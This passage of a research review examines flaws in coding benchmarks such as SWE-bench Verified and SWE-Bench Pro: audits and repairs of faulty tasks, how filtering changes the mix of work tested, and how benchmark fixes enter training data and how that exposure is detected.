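A model without further help approved it because the test matched the gold patch, and SPICE approved it too. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code searched the repository and found that Django's tests for other obsolete features also check the exact wording of warnings. They concluded that the wording was part of the intended behaviour. But a project's habit of testing exact messages doesn't help a model predict the wording of this one.

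The paper's own tool, ExLabel, labelled the task correctly. It predicts whether the description is too unclear for the task to be solved and whether the tests are inadequate. The researchers first run it on tasks that people have already labelled. After each one, the model compares its answer with the human label and records a lesson. It can also correct or delete earlier lessons. For a new task, ExLabel retrieves the three most relevant lessons and gives them to the model. For django-15869, it retrieved a warning against tests so specific that they reject reasonable alternatives.

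ExLabel wrongly flags an average of 3.3% of clear descriptions and 15.1% of adequate test suites across three models and two sets of tasks, one in Python and one in seven other languages. The rate for test suites ranges from 6.4% to 30.1%. On the Python tasks, the published scores for one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, imply that ExLabel found 52 of the 56 inadequate test suites but also flagged 23 of the 109 adequate ones.

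A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. In the set with seven other languages, only 26 of 573 descriptions were unclear. The same model found 9 of them and wrongly flagged 32 clear ones. Its false positive rate was 5.9%, but more than three-quarters of its flags were mistakes. Real tasks will be harder to judge than these, because the researchers kept only tasks that all human reviewers agreed on.

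False alarms matter less when there are tasks to spare, as in the collections that companies use to train models. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* recorded an AI agent's attempts at 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on the successful attempts. The model resolved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on all 2,309 successful attempts. ExLabel discarded 3,276 of the tasks, which left 1,087 successful attempts, and training on these instead raised the result to 66.2%.

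So the model learned more from fewer than half as many examples. But not every filter helps. The trained model scored 57.6% after SPICE discarded 4,124 tasks, but only 51% after the model without lessons discarded 2,140, which was worse than no filtering. ExLabel had also learned from reviewers' labels for SWE-bench tasks, so it may have favoured training tasks that resemble SWE-bench Verified. If it did, the gain would be smaller on other work.

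The detector by Aggarwal and Hu, which flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, checks only whether tests are too strict, which is easier to judge reliably than a broader question. Each of its two models scores the tests from 1 to 4. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A 4 means they check how the fix was written, for instance by calling a new function that the description never names.

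The model must list everything the tests require, mark what the description leaves open, and for each open point describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests. A person can then easily check its flags. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if two models both give it at least a 3. In their final test, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks, compared with 4% for the pair. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair, so using two models mainly guards against happening to choose the less careful one.

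If the measured error rates hold for all of SWE-bench Verified, about 100 of the 117 flagged tasks are faulty. The rates may not hold, because Aggarwal and Hu measured them on clear cases. The two models agreed less often on the full benchmark than on those cases, which suggests that ordinary tasks are harder to judge. On SWE-Bench Pro, where descriptions are longer and more detailed, the two models found 78% of the known faulty tasks, compared with 97% on SWE-bench.

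### Audits by agents and engineers

An agent that can open files and run programs can check more than the text of a task. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit tasks from 168 benchmarks. In one version of the audit, the agent read only the task and its tests, and in the other it also read records of models' attempts and the test output.

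Across eight benchmarks, reading the task alone revealed, on average, only 53% of the major faults that the agent found when it also had the attempts. Reading the task alone also revealed some faults that the version with the attempts missed, so neither version replaces the other. People checked 25 of the major faults that the version with the attempts reported in SWE-bench Verified and confirmed 92% of them. However, the agent found only 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently corrected.

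In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit in which agents and people checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then examined these 286 in two separate ways.

In the first, investigator agents based on Codex had access to each task's repository and could run tests, study why attempts had failed and look for conventions in nearby code that would resolve an apparent ambiguity. Several agents investigated each task independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

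In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before looking at the automatic analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. The two processes agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. They differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

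OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro it had made five months earlier. The estimate could be too low or too high, and nobody has measured by how much. It leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that passed the first filter, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed those tasks. The engineers may also have called some good tasks broken. They saw only suspicious tasks, and OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in sound ones to check how often this happened.

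Audits that begin with failed attempts can reveal tests that reject correct patches, but they also miss weak tests that accept wrong ones, because the model passes and nobody has a reason to look. OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that a model kept failing, and *SWE-Bench++* reserved its human review for tasks that models failed to solve. A builder who corrects only the faults such audits find will raise scores, even if most of the benchmark's errors were already inflating them. Finding weak tests requires a similar review of patches that passed.

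### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro before releasing the second version in October 2026. In early rounds, they repaired 40 software images and revised the instructions of several hundred tasks, but removed no tasks. Two further audits then checked for any remaining faults.

In the artifact audit, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch without running anything. It looked for requirements that appear only in the tests, contradictions, missing files, behaviour that no test checks, and instructions that reveal the solution. Very long lists of requirements were a warning sign because they often restated the gold patch. After human review, the audit had flagged 161 tasks.

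For the failure audit, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task. A language model then reviewed each failed run to decide whether the tested model or the task was at fault. It faulted the task if the tests had rejected a patch that followed a reasonable reading of the instruction. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. The total of 200 flagged tasks happens to equal the number that OpenAI's agents judged broken in a separate audit.

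Attempts at the vuls task revealed a mismatch between its instruction and its hidden test. Vuls is a program that scans computers for security weaknesses, and the task is to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. The test includes an application whose name vuls can't read, in a folder called "Sample.app". Two of the systems reported the folder's name instead, as instructed. The test requires "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending, but the instruction didn't mention this and required names to be preserved exactly.

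Next, 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours checking every flag. They had to decide whether each flag was correct and cite the line that proved it. A second engineer reviewed the high-priority cases. The flag was wrong in 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged because the instruction supposedly gave away the solution. Automatically editing every flagged task would have damaged some good instructions.

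If the claim was true, the engineers followed the rule that an instruction must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. They could add a missing requirement to the instruction, but they could not change a test to suit the instruction or rewrite a correct instruction to suit a wrong test. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the task.

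A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from each edited instruction alone. Dan and colleagues accepted the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. For the vuls task, the edited instruction says to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they tested solved the task after this edit, though none had solved it before.

A final review of the whole set led to edits in 340 more tasks. The results, with each task counted once under its main fault, were:

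| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests are weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

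The remaining 251 tasks needed no individual repair, so the second version has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, for every task, the gold patch passes and the empty patch fails.

Faulty grading was the most common problem, and a reader of the issues and tests would hardly notice it. Many scripts ran out of memory or time because they ran an entire repository's tests when only one part mattered. In other cases, the software that runs tests in parallel started up to 128 processes for a small file and crashed. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of fail-to-pass tests included a whole file, so one unrelated failure in that file would make a correct patch fail.

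The two audits also missed most of the unstated requirements. Only 25 of the 119 repairs in that row came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from the final review. Some of those 94 were probably small clarifications that a strong model could have managed without, but a builder who stops after one automatic audit will probably leave many requirements unstated.

### Repair or discard

If the grading software is at fault, repairing it is better than discarding the task, because the fix doesn't change what the model has to do and the builder can check it by rerunning old patches. The choice is harder when the instruction and the tests don't match. The builder can then add to the instruction, loosen the tests or discard the task, and each of these can introduce a new error.

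An added requirement can give away part of the solution. The vuls edit reveals little because it specifies only how to treat one ending, and the model still has to write the scanner. But for pylint-4551, a fair instruction would have to name the function `get_annotation`, which would also reveal that the developers put the logic in a separate helper. Dan and colleagues discarded 22 tasks with unstated requirements, including those whose tests depended on incidental details of the gold patch.

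The repairs also removed hints from the original instructions. One instruction for the email program Tutanota identified the block of code to change around a named decryption function. The new version specifies only which error the application should report when decryption fails. This is a good example for other repairs because it describes something a user of the code could observe.

Blind re-implementation tests whether an instruction gives an engineer enough information. It can't detect a hint that reveals too much, since such a hint makes the engineer more likely to pass. The scores don't show whether a repair gave too much away either. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system had failed 18 before the repair, and all the strongest systems solved 15 afterwards. The original tasks may have been impossible, or the edits may have made them easy. A second reviewer could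 check for excessive hints directly by comparing the new text with the gold patch.

Loosening the tests leaves the instruction unchanged, but it can let wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu required that each loosened test still fail on the snapshot, that the gold patch pass, and that patches which had resolved the task before still do so. None of these conditions prevents a test from becoming too lenient. One loosened Pylint test accepts any full file path that mentions Pylint, even an invented one such as "/tmp/pylint" that nothing in the issue justifies. A builder who loosens tests should therefore run patches known to be wrong and check that they still fail.

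Dan and colleagues refused to loosen tests because doing so changes what the benchmark measures. They also rarely strengthened weak tests. In a second Flipt task, the tests for a new storage layer covered only error cases, so a version that never stored or found anything would pass. The engineers could have written better tests, as *SWE-ABS* did automatically for SWE-bench Verified, but they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests and added a single check to the other. Discarding tasks avoids new tests that are too strict, but it also loses tasks whose descriptions may have been good.

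A builder can also keep doubtful tasks and label them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection meant mainly for training, labels tasks with likely causes of failure, such as flaky tests or reliance on outside services, so that users can decide which to exclude. This suits training data better than a public benchmark, because people training models have different needs, while everyone using a benchmark should report a score on the same tasks.

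For a benchmark, discarding a faulty task is safer than repairing it whenever the repair would require new tests or reveal how the solution works. But faulty tasks are not a random sample, so removing them changes the kind of work that remains, even when every decision to discard is right.

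## How the filters change the kind of work that is tested

A benchmark builder who accepts only pull requests with a linked issue, a fail-to-pass test and a working environment excludes whole kinds of programming before anyone checks the tasks for faults. Screening for clear descriptions and fair tests then removes a larger share of long tasks than of short ones.

### What each filter removes

A change can have a fail-to-pass test only if it alters something that a test can detect. Refactoring reorganises code without altering what it does, so a test of the program's behaviour passes both before and after. The builder therefore finds no fail-to-pass test and discards the task. Most documentation changes are discarded for the same reason. Configuration changes often take effect outside the test suite, and design work may consist of a discussion with no code to run. Requiring a linked issue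 for every task probably removes more work of this kind, because maintainers can tidy their own code without reporting a problem first.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro into bug fixes, feature requests and other work. Only 2 of the 1,231 tasks counted as other work, and both were refactorings.

A new feature can have a fail-to-pass test, but the test often calls a new function by name. SWE-bench's filter for missing-name errors is meant to remove such tasks. SWE-Bench Pro gives the model the names that the tests use and doesn't require a linked issue, which may be why 43.2% of its public tasks are feature requests, compared with 13.6% in SWE-bench Verified.

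To test other kinds of work, benchmark builders have to make the tasks differently. For *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied coding discussions on GitHub and Stack Overflow and identified eight kinds of work, including refactoring, performance optimisation, configuration and understanding existing code. To test understanding, they had GPT-5 write questions about a pull request and a checklist for grading the answers. For configuration, they removed or replaced packages in a working set-up file and kept the cases that reliably broke the project.

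Real changes also mix these categories. *SWE-bench* tasks normally get a single label, but *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings from real commits, allows several. It labels 41.2% of its tasks as involving a bug fix and 43.5% as involving a new feature. A refactoring can thus pass the usual filters if it also changes behaviour, but the fail-to-pass tests will then mainly check that change.

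Requiring a working environment removes most of the remaining pull requests. Xu and colleagues started with about 50,000 good pull requests, and automatic set-up produced a usable environment for around 2% of them. Thirty experts then read the error logs and fixed what they could, which raised the share to about 8%. Which tasks survive depends heavily on how much effort a builder spends on set-up. Projects that need databases, compiled components or old versions of other packages are the most likely to drop out, and old snapshots are more likely to drop out than recent ones.

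Screening for clear issues and fair tests favours bugs that a user can demonstrate in a few lines. OpenAI's example of a good task is a report about SymPy's `kernS` function. The issue contains an expression that makes the function crash, and the hidden test runs the same expression.

This screening removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks they read, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 passed, or about 12%, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. A longer change involves more decisions, so there are more places where the issue can leave a choice open but the tests accept only certain answers.

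Builders also select for difficulty, since a benchmark can't rank models that all solve every task. If they keep the tasks that models fail, they collect faulty tasks too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and a model resolves 80% of the sound tasks and 5% of the faulty ones. It fails 180 sound tasks and 95 faulty ones, so a benchmark made from its failures would be 35% faulty. If the model resolved 95% of the sound tasks instead, the benchmark would be 68% faulty.

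Selecting by the size of the gold patch avoids this problem but changes the mix in another way, because a minimum size will tend to remove more bug fixes than features. Deng and colleagues excluded edits of up to 10 lines from SWE-Bench Pro. In a set of 381 tasks that Kim and colleagues drew from the two benchmarks, the median gold patch edits 36 lines for a bug fix and 118 for a feature request.

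### The mix in SWE-bench Verified

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, consider the benchmark limited because it concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 more than an hour. The estimates cover deciding on a solution and writing it, and assume an engineer who can find one. More than a fifth of the tasks in the original SWE-bench would take over an hour, compared with 9% in SWE-bench Verified.

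The gold patches are correspondingly small. In the 95-task sample for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they change about 17 lines on average. SWE-Bench Pro differs on almost every count:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 86.4% | 56.5% (public tasks) |
| Feature requests | 13.6% | 43.2% (public tasks) |
| Files changed, average | 1.3 | 4.1 |
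| Lines changed, average | about 17 (METR's sample) | 107 |
| Very small changes | 161 of 500 tasks need only one or two lines | excluded |
| Limit on tasks from one project | none | about 100 |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and, based on counts by Kim and colleagues, between 38% and 48% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest together supply another 19% of Verified. A model that knows Django well therefore has a considerable advantage on both versions.

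Researchers don't fully agree on what kinds of task the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues list only bug fixing, whereas Kim and colleagues count 68 feature requests. One of these, django-13809, asks for an option to skip certain checks when starting Django's development server, which doesn't look like a bug fix. Kim and colleagues used a classifier, and people who checked a sample of its labels found 95% correct, so the figures are probably close.

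This mix is harder to compare with developers' ordinary work. The best data come from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents. In the version that Kim and colleagues used, only 27% of the 5,851 sessions opened with a request to write new code or debug existing code, which roughly correspond to feature requests and bug fixes. Of these requests, they kept the 718 that users had written themselves, and 59% of those were bug fixes. This figure is less certain because they had to discard more than half of the requests. Most of the discarded requests were text that a tool had generated. But the figure suggests that even within these two kinds of work, SWE-bench Verified overrepresents bug fixes.

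### From a bug report to a specification

SWE-Bench Pro gives the model a list of requirements and the interfaces (the names, inputs and locations of functions and classes). This makes the hidden tests fairer, because the model doesn't have to guess these details, but it also removes some of the decisions a developer would make when starting from a bug report.

One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The issue is a proposal to use Google Books as a fallback when Amazon has no data on a book. The requirements name the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, the file it belongs in and the existing method it should use to save its results. The model must also try Google Books only if the request sets two particular options, and add new source identifiers to a record without replacing the old ones. A developer with only the issue would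 have to work out most of this by reading the code.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives. But the requirements also give the model information it would otherwise have to work out, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores. Deng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of implementing a change from detailed instructions, not of resolving ambiguity.

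*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tries to separate the effects by varying what the model learns about each new name. The shortest useful hint covers only names that appear in both the gold patch and the hidden tests. For a function that the patch defines and the tests call, it gives the function's name, its file and how to call it. In one task, a model has to extend Ansible, a tool for managing computers, with a function that chooses a suitable language setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a fuller hint for this task from the gold patch, in the style of SWE-Bench Pro. The fuller hint is 13 times as long as the shortest one and adds the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

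The model DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 7 of 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks without hints, 20 with the short hints and 49 with the full ones. Most of the gain came from the descriptions of behaviour, which also reveal more of the solution. But the result did not hold up in another comparison on the same tasks, where the full hints had a different layout and DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved only 19. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 39 with those full hints and 50 with the short ones. Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

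Short hints also can't make every task fair, because a hidden test may require an exact error message or return value as well as a name. Dan and colleagues would add these requirements to the instruction. Correct solutions would then pass, but the model would have less to work out about what the user needs.

### Requests in the style of real users

Developers usually give a coding assistant far less information than a benchmark does. Kim and colleagues compared the 718 requests from SWE-chat with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Only 5.4% of users' bug reports said what the program should do instead, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks. Steps for reproducing the bug appeared in 8.9% of users' reports and 66.9% of the benchmarks'. Among feature requests, 8.9% of those from users gave a reason for wanting the feature, compared with 96.1% of those in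 the benchmarks.

An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), also rewrote issues as developers might put them to an assistant. Kim and colleagues object that it changed several properties of the text at once, so the cause of a change in scores is hard to find. They therefore varied content and style separately. They divided each description into parts, such as the problem, the steps to reproduce the problem and the desired behaviour, and rewrote the parts in a casual tone. They then gave the models combinations of parts that matched what users include. One complete request was "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

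Seven models attempted 381 tasks in both forms, three times each. All of them scored lower on the realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, although the models around it had very similar scores.

The casual style had no consistent effect. In further tests with four models, removing reproduction steps, environment details and other extra information from bug reports lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, removing the user's reason lowered scores by 3.4 points, but the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

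Kim and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overstate how well models perform in everyday use. But part of the drop may come from unfair grading. The hidden tests stay the same when the desired behaviour is removed from the request, so some of them test behaviour the request doesn't mention. A model that makes a different but reasonable choice then fails, whereas a real user could correct it in the next message. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

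### Brief prompts and other kinds of work

Brief requests need grading that accepts more than one answer. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. Its 284 tasks, drawn from 18 repositories, cover three kinds of work that the usual filters mostly exclude.

In 124 tasks, the model must answer a question about a code base, usually by running the program and observing it. The instructions leave a lot unspecified, as a colleague's question would, and the answer must meet every criterion.

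Another 90 tasks ask the model to write tests. The graders run these tests on the working code, then replace the relevant code with an empty version and run them again. The tests must fail on the empty version, and they must also cover the cases in the rubric. In one task, the empty version always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had tested a situation in which zero was the right answer, so its test passed on the empty version too.

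The remaining 70 tasks are refactorings, with gold patches about 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. About two-thirds of them specify an interface, which makes their instructions less open. Tests check that the program still works, and the rubric checks that the model has reorganised the code. On the tests alone, every model would score between 60% and 80%. Rubric pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, often because models had left old code in place or only partly merged duplicated code. This is further evidence that tests of behaviour can't measure refactoring by themselves.

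Rubrics can be more flexible than tests. If a criterion gives a location for shared code only as an example, the grader has to accept another sensible location. But a rubric can contain unstated requirements. One question was why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 demonstrated the cause with a running copy of the service, but failed because it hadn't also shown what happens when a reply matches no user. The grader can also make mistakes, although Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the main results, agreed closely with people on a sample of 200 criteria.

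### How the mix can reverse a ranking

The two leading systems in *SWE Atlas* swap places depending on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.4 on refactoring, 48.6% to 44.3%, but loses on writing tests, 38.5% to 44.4%. With so few tasks, these gaps could be chance. If they are real, the mix of tasks in a benchmark can determine which system comes first.

Take two invented systems with fixed success rates. System A resolves 80% of bug fixes and 30% of refactorings, and system B resolves 70% and 60%. The builder starts with 600 bug fixes and 400 refactorings, and then discards all the refactorings because they have no fail-to-pass test:

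| Tasks | Resolved by A | Resolved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 bug fixes | 480 (80%) | 420 (70%) |
| 400 refactorings | 120 (30%) | 240 (60%) |
| All 1,000 before the filter | 600 (60%) | 660 (66%) |
| 600 after the filter | 480 (80%) | 420 (70%) |

B leads by 6 points before the filter and trails by 10 after it. If *q* is the share of tasks that are refactorings, A scores 80 − 50*q* per cent and B scores 70 − 10*q* per cent. They tie at *q* = 0.25, so B is the better choice for anyone whose work is more than a quarter refactoring.

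The mix of tasks affects the size of an experimental result in the same way. In the study by Kim and colleagues, realistic requests lowered scores by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. The average drop was 6.4 points because half of the tasks were feature requests. With the proportions of SWE-bench Verified, the same two drops would average 8.4 points.

### Checks a builder can run

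Before filtering, benchmark builders can label each candidate task by kind of work, project, patch size and estimated completion time. If they count the tasks with each label after every filter, they can see which filters change the mix. They should allow more than one kind of work per task, since real changes often combine several.

Comparing the selected tasks with the rejected ones is also useful, provided that it covers the kind of work. Kim and colleagues could use only tasks whose descriptions contained every type of information they wanted to vary. They checked whether this selection favored easier tasks, smaller patches or a few projects, and found the opposite. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of the selected tasks and 63.0% of the rejected ones. But the selection also raised the share of feature requests from 31% to 50%, because a bug report needed five types of information and a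 feature request only three. If the selected tasks had the same mix of bug fixes and features as the rejected ones, the model would have scored about 57% on them, so the change in mix explains about 3 of the 9 points between the two groups.

A low score on the rejected tasks doesn't prove that they are hard, because some may be impossible. OpenAI dealt with this by grouping tasks by how long they were estimated to take and comparing scores within each group. Scores within each group were about the same on SWE-bench Lite as on the original SWE-bench, which suggests that Lite's overall score was higher because it had a larger share of easy tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, scores within the groups were higher than on the original, most clearly in the two easiest groups, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

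To measure how much a few projects dominate a benchmark, Kim and colleagues calculate an effective number of projects, 1/(*p₁*² + … + *p_k*²), where *pᵢ* is the share of tasks from project *i*. Twelve projects with equal shares would give 12. Django supplies 37% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, which limits its effective number to at most 5.8, the value if the other 11 projects had equal shares.

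Published results should include a score for each kind of work as well as the total. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 overall, 94.9% to 93.2%. On a separate list of 51 hard tasks, Sonnet 5 leads 88.2% to 58.8%. However, scores on small groups of tasks are imprecise. For the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that take more than an hour, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

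If a benchmark reports a separate score for each kind of work, readers can weight the scores by how much of each kind they do. They can't do this for kinds of work that the filters have removed completely, so the benchmark's builders should also list those.

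## How fixes enter training data, and how exposure is inferred

Most tasks that survive these filters come from popular open-source projects, and companies train coding models on the same projects. Few companies publish their training data, so researchers study open collections of code to find out how fixes enter training data. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one of the largest collections, which they built and used to train the StarCoder2 models, in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*.

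### Later versions of the same project

Lozhkov and colleagues took the code from the latest version of each project's main branch in an archive dated 6 September 2023. A fix merged in 2021 is in that version unless somebody rewrote the code before the archive date. The collection therefore contains answers to SWE-bench tasks, even though SWE-bench came out a month later. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects in The Stack v2, along with 78.9% of the gold patches. For five other bug-fixing benchmarks in Python and Java, the share of patches found was between 62% and 78%.

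Some newer training sets include a project's whole history, so that models can learn how developers change code. A fix then appears many times, because every later version of the file still contains it. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) searched for the fixes of 2,229 SWE-bench tasks in later versions of the files they changed. A version counted if it contained at least 90% of the lines the fix added, ignoring very short lines. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the main branch and 24 across all branches. The median was 10 for Django and 44 for the plotting library Matplotlib.

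These counts are less reliable for the 23% of fixes that add only one or two substantial lines, because the same lines can appear in a file by coincidence. The number of copies matters because earlier research found that models memorize a text more often if it is repeated in the training data, though that research used exact copies. Chopra trained no models and makes no claim about how near copies affect benchmark scores.

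### Copies, discussions and release notes

Code also spreads from one project to another. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) found that 15.5% of the 583 million files in The Stack v2 appear in more than one open-source project. A copy can preserve a fix that the original project has since rewritten. Wu and colleagues found that for about 3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the fix was missing from the project's latest version but present in The Stack v2, probably because the dataset had picked up an outdated copy. The share was around 10% in the Java benchmarks.

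A pull request can supply almost a whole task in one document. Lozhkov and colleagues included about 3.3 million pull requests with their review comments in their training data, and kept only those that had been approved or merged. They limited projects with more than 1,000 pull requests to about 100 each, so any particular Django fix was unlikely to enter the data as a pull request. A company that collects pull requests without such a limit would include far more of these fixes.

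Issues are a separate source, and SWE-bench uses their text for its task descriptions. *StarCoder* (2023) lists about 30.9 million GitHub issues, which made up 7% of the training data for the first StarCoder model.

Release notes can reveal what a hidden test requires without containing any code from the fix. In django-14725, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, while working on this task, recalled that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. Lozhkov and colleagues collected documentation for popular packages, and projects often publish their release notes there.

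Fixes can also enter training data through the benchmark itself. SWE-bench publishes its task descriptions, gold patches and tests, and other researchers copy the tasks into evaluation tools and new datasets. Many teams that submit results also publish logs of their agents' attempts. A log of a successful attempt contains a working fix, even if it differs from the gold patch.

### What filters can remove

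Deleting the benchmark's files from training data closes only this last route. The fix was in the project before anyone made a task from it, and it remains in later versions, copies and discussions of the project.

Canary strings have the same limitation. A canary string is a unique piece of text that builders put in their benchmark files so that companies can find and exclude documents that contain it. It works only if companies search for it and people who copy the tasks keep it. Django's source code and release notes don't contain SWE-bench's canary, because Django's developers had no reason to add it. OpenAI recommends canary strings and password-protected files for new benchmarks. These can protect privately written tasks, but not a fix that has been public for years.

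A company could leave the 12 projects out of its training data, as teams that build training data for coding agents often do, but filtering by project name misses forks and copies under other names. A date limit set before the fix is more reliable because it keeps the fix out of both snapshots and histories. But to protect a whole benchmark, the limit would have to precede the oldest fix, and the training data would lack years of later changes to widely used software.

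The most direct way to check for exposure is to search every training document for the lines of the gold patches. Lozhkov and colleagues ran such a search for five benchmarks, including the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, but not for SWE-bench. Chopra points out that if a training set includes project histories, the search must cover every version of a file on every branch. Deleting files identical to the fixed one typically removes one version and leaves the other 18.

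Companies use software that groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group. This reduces the number of copies but doesn't reliably remove a fix. If the software keeps the newest file, that file will normally contain the fix. If it ignores dates, it may keep a version from before or after the fix.

The order of the two steps also matters. If a company searches for fixes before grouping, it can delete every fixed version and keep the newest version without the fix. Searching after grouping takes less work, but deleting the one remaining copy may leave only much older versions of the file, or none. Chopra inferred this from the software's rules and did not test it on real training data.

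SWE-Bench Pro relies on licences as a legal barrier to training on its public tasks, which come from projects with copyleft licences. These licences require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it under the same licence. Some model developers avoid such code, and Lozhkov and colleagues excluded it from The Stack v2. But a licence filter usually checks only the project where it finds a file, so it can miss copyleft code that somebody copied into a project with a different licence.

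Jahanshahi and Mockus traced reused files to the projects where they first appeared. They found that about 2.9 million files in The Stack v2 came from projects with restrictive licences, although the dataset listed them under a permissive licence or none. These files are only 0.5% of the dataset, but they show that a restrictive licence doesn't guarantee that a project's code is absent from it.

Other developers may not filter by licence. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that, among the early code models it examined, only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid copyleft code. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) covers 18 models and could confirm from their documentation that the developers of two, LLaMA and StarCoder2, had excluded copyleft code from at least part of the training data.

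OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro's licences may have helped, but it was also newer, so its files had less time to spread.

### Public, collected or memorized

*AgentSeal*, an automated audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a fix is publicly available online, that someone has collected it for training, and that a model has memorized it. Even if the first two are true, the model may not have memorized the fix.

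Most of the audit's evidence concerns public availability. About 75% of the gold patches are visible on their project's main branch. For 234 tasks (32%), text from the gold patch also appears in other public repositories. But the audit had no dates for these copies, and some may come from people who copied the benchmark after its release, so the copies don't establish that a fix was available before a particular model's training cutoff.

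The evidence of corpus membership is weaker. Only 12 tasks matched the audit's index of code from training collections. The audit also describes 76 source repositories as probable members of The Stack v2, but the benchmark uses only 41, so the 76 must be a count of something else. *AgentSeal* didn't query any models, so it provides no evidence of memorization.

### Why probability tests miss small fixes

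If a company doesn't disclose its training data, researchers have to infer what is in it from the model's behaviour. This is called membership inference. Most methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Wu and colleagues tried four common methods:

- Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text on average. A low loss suggests that the model has seen it.
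- The zlib method divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if it is new.
- Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens, which should be less surprising in familiar text.
- The reference method compares the loss with that of another model, to allow for text that any model would find easy.

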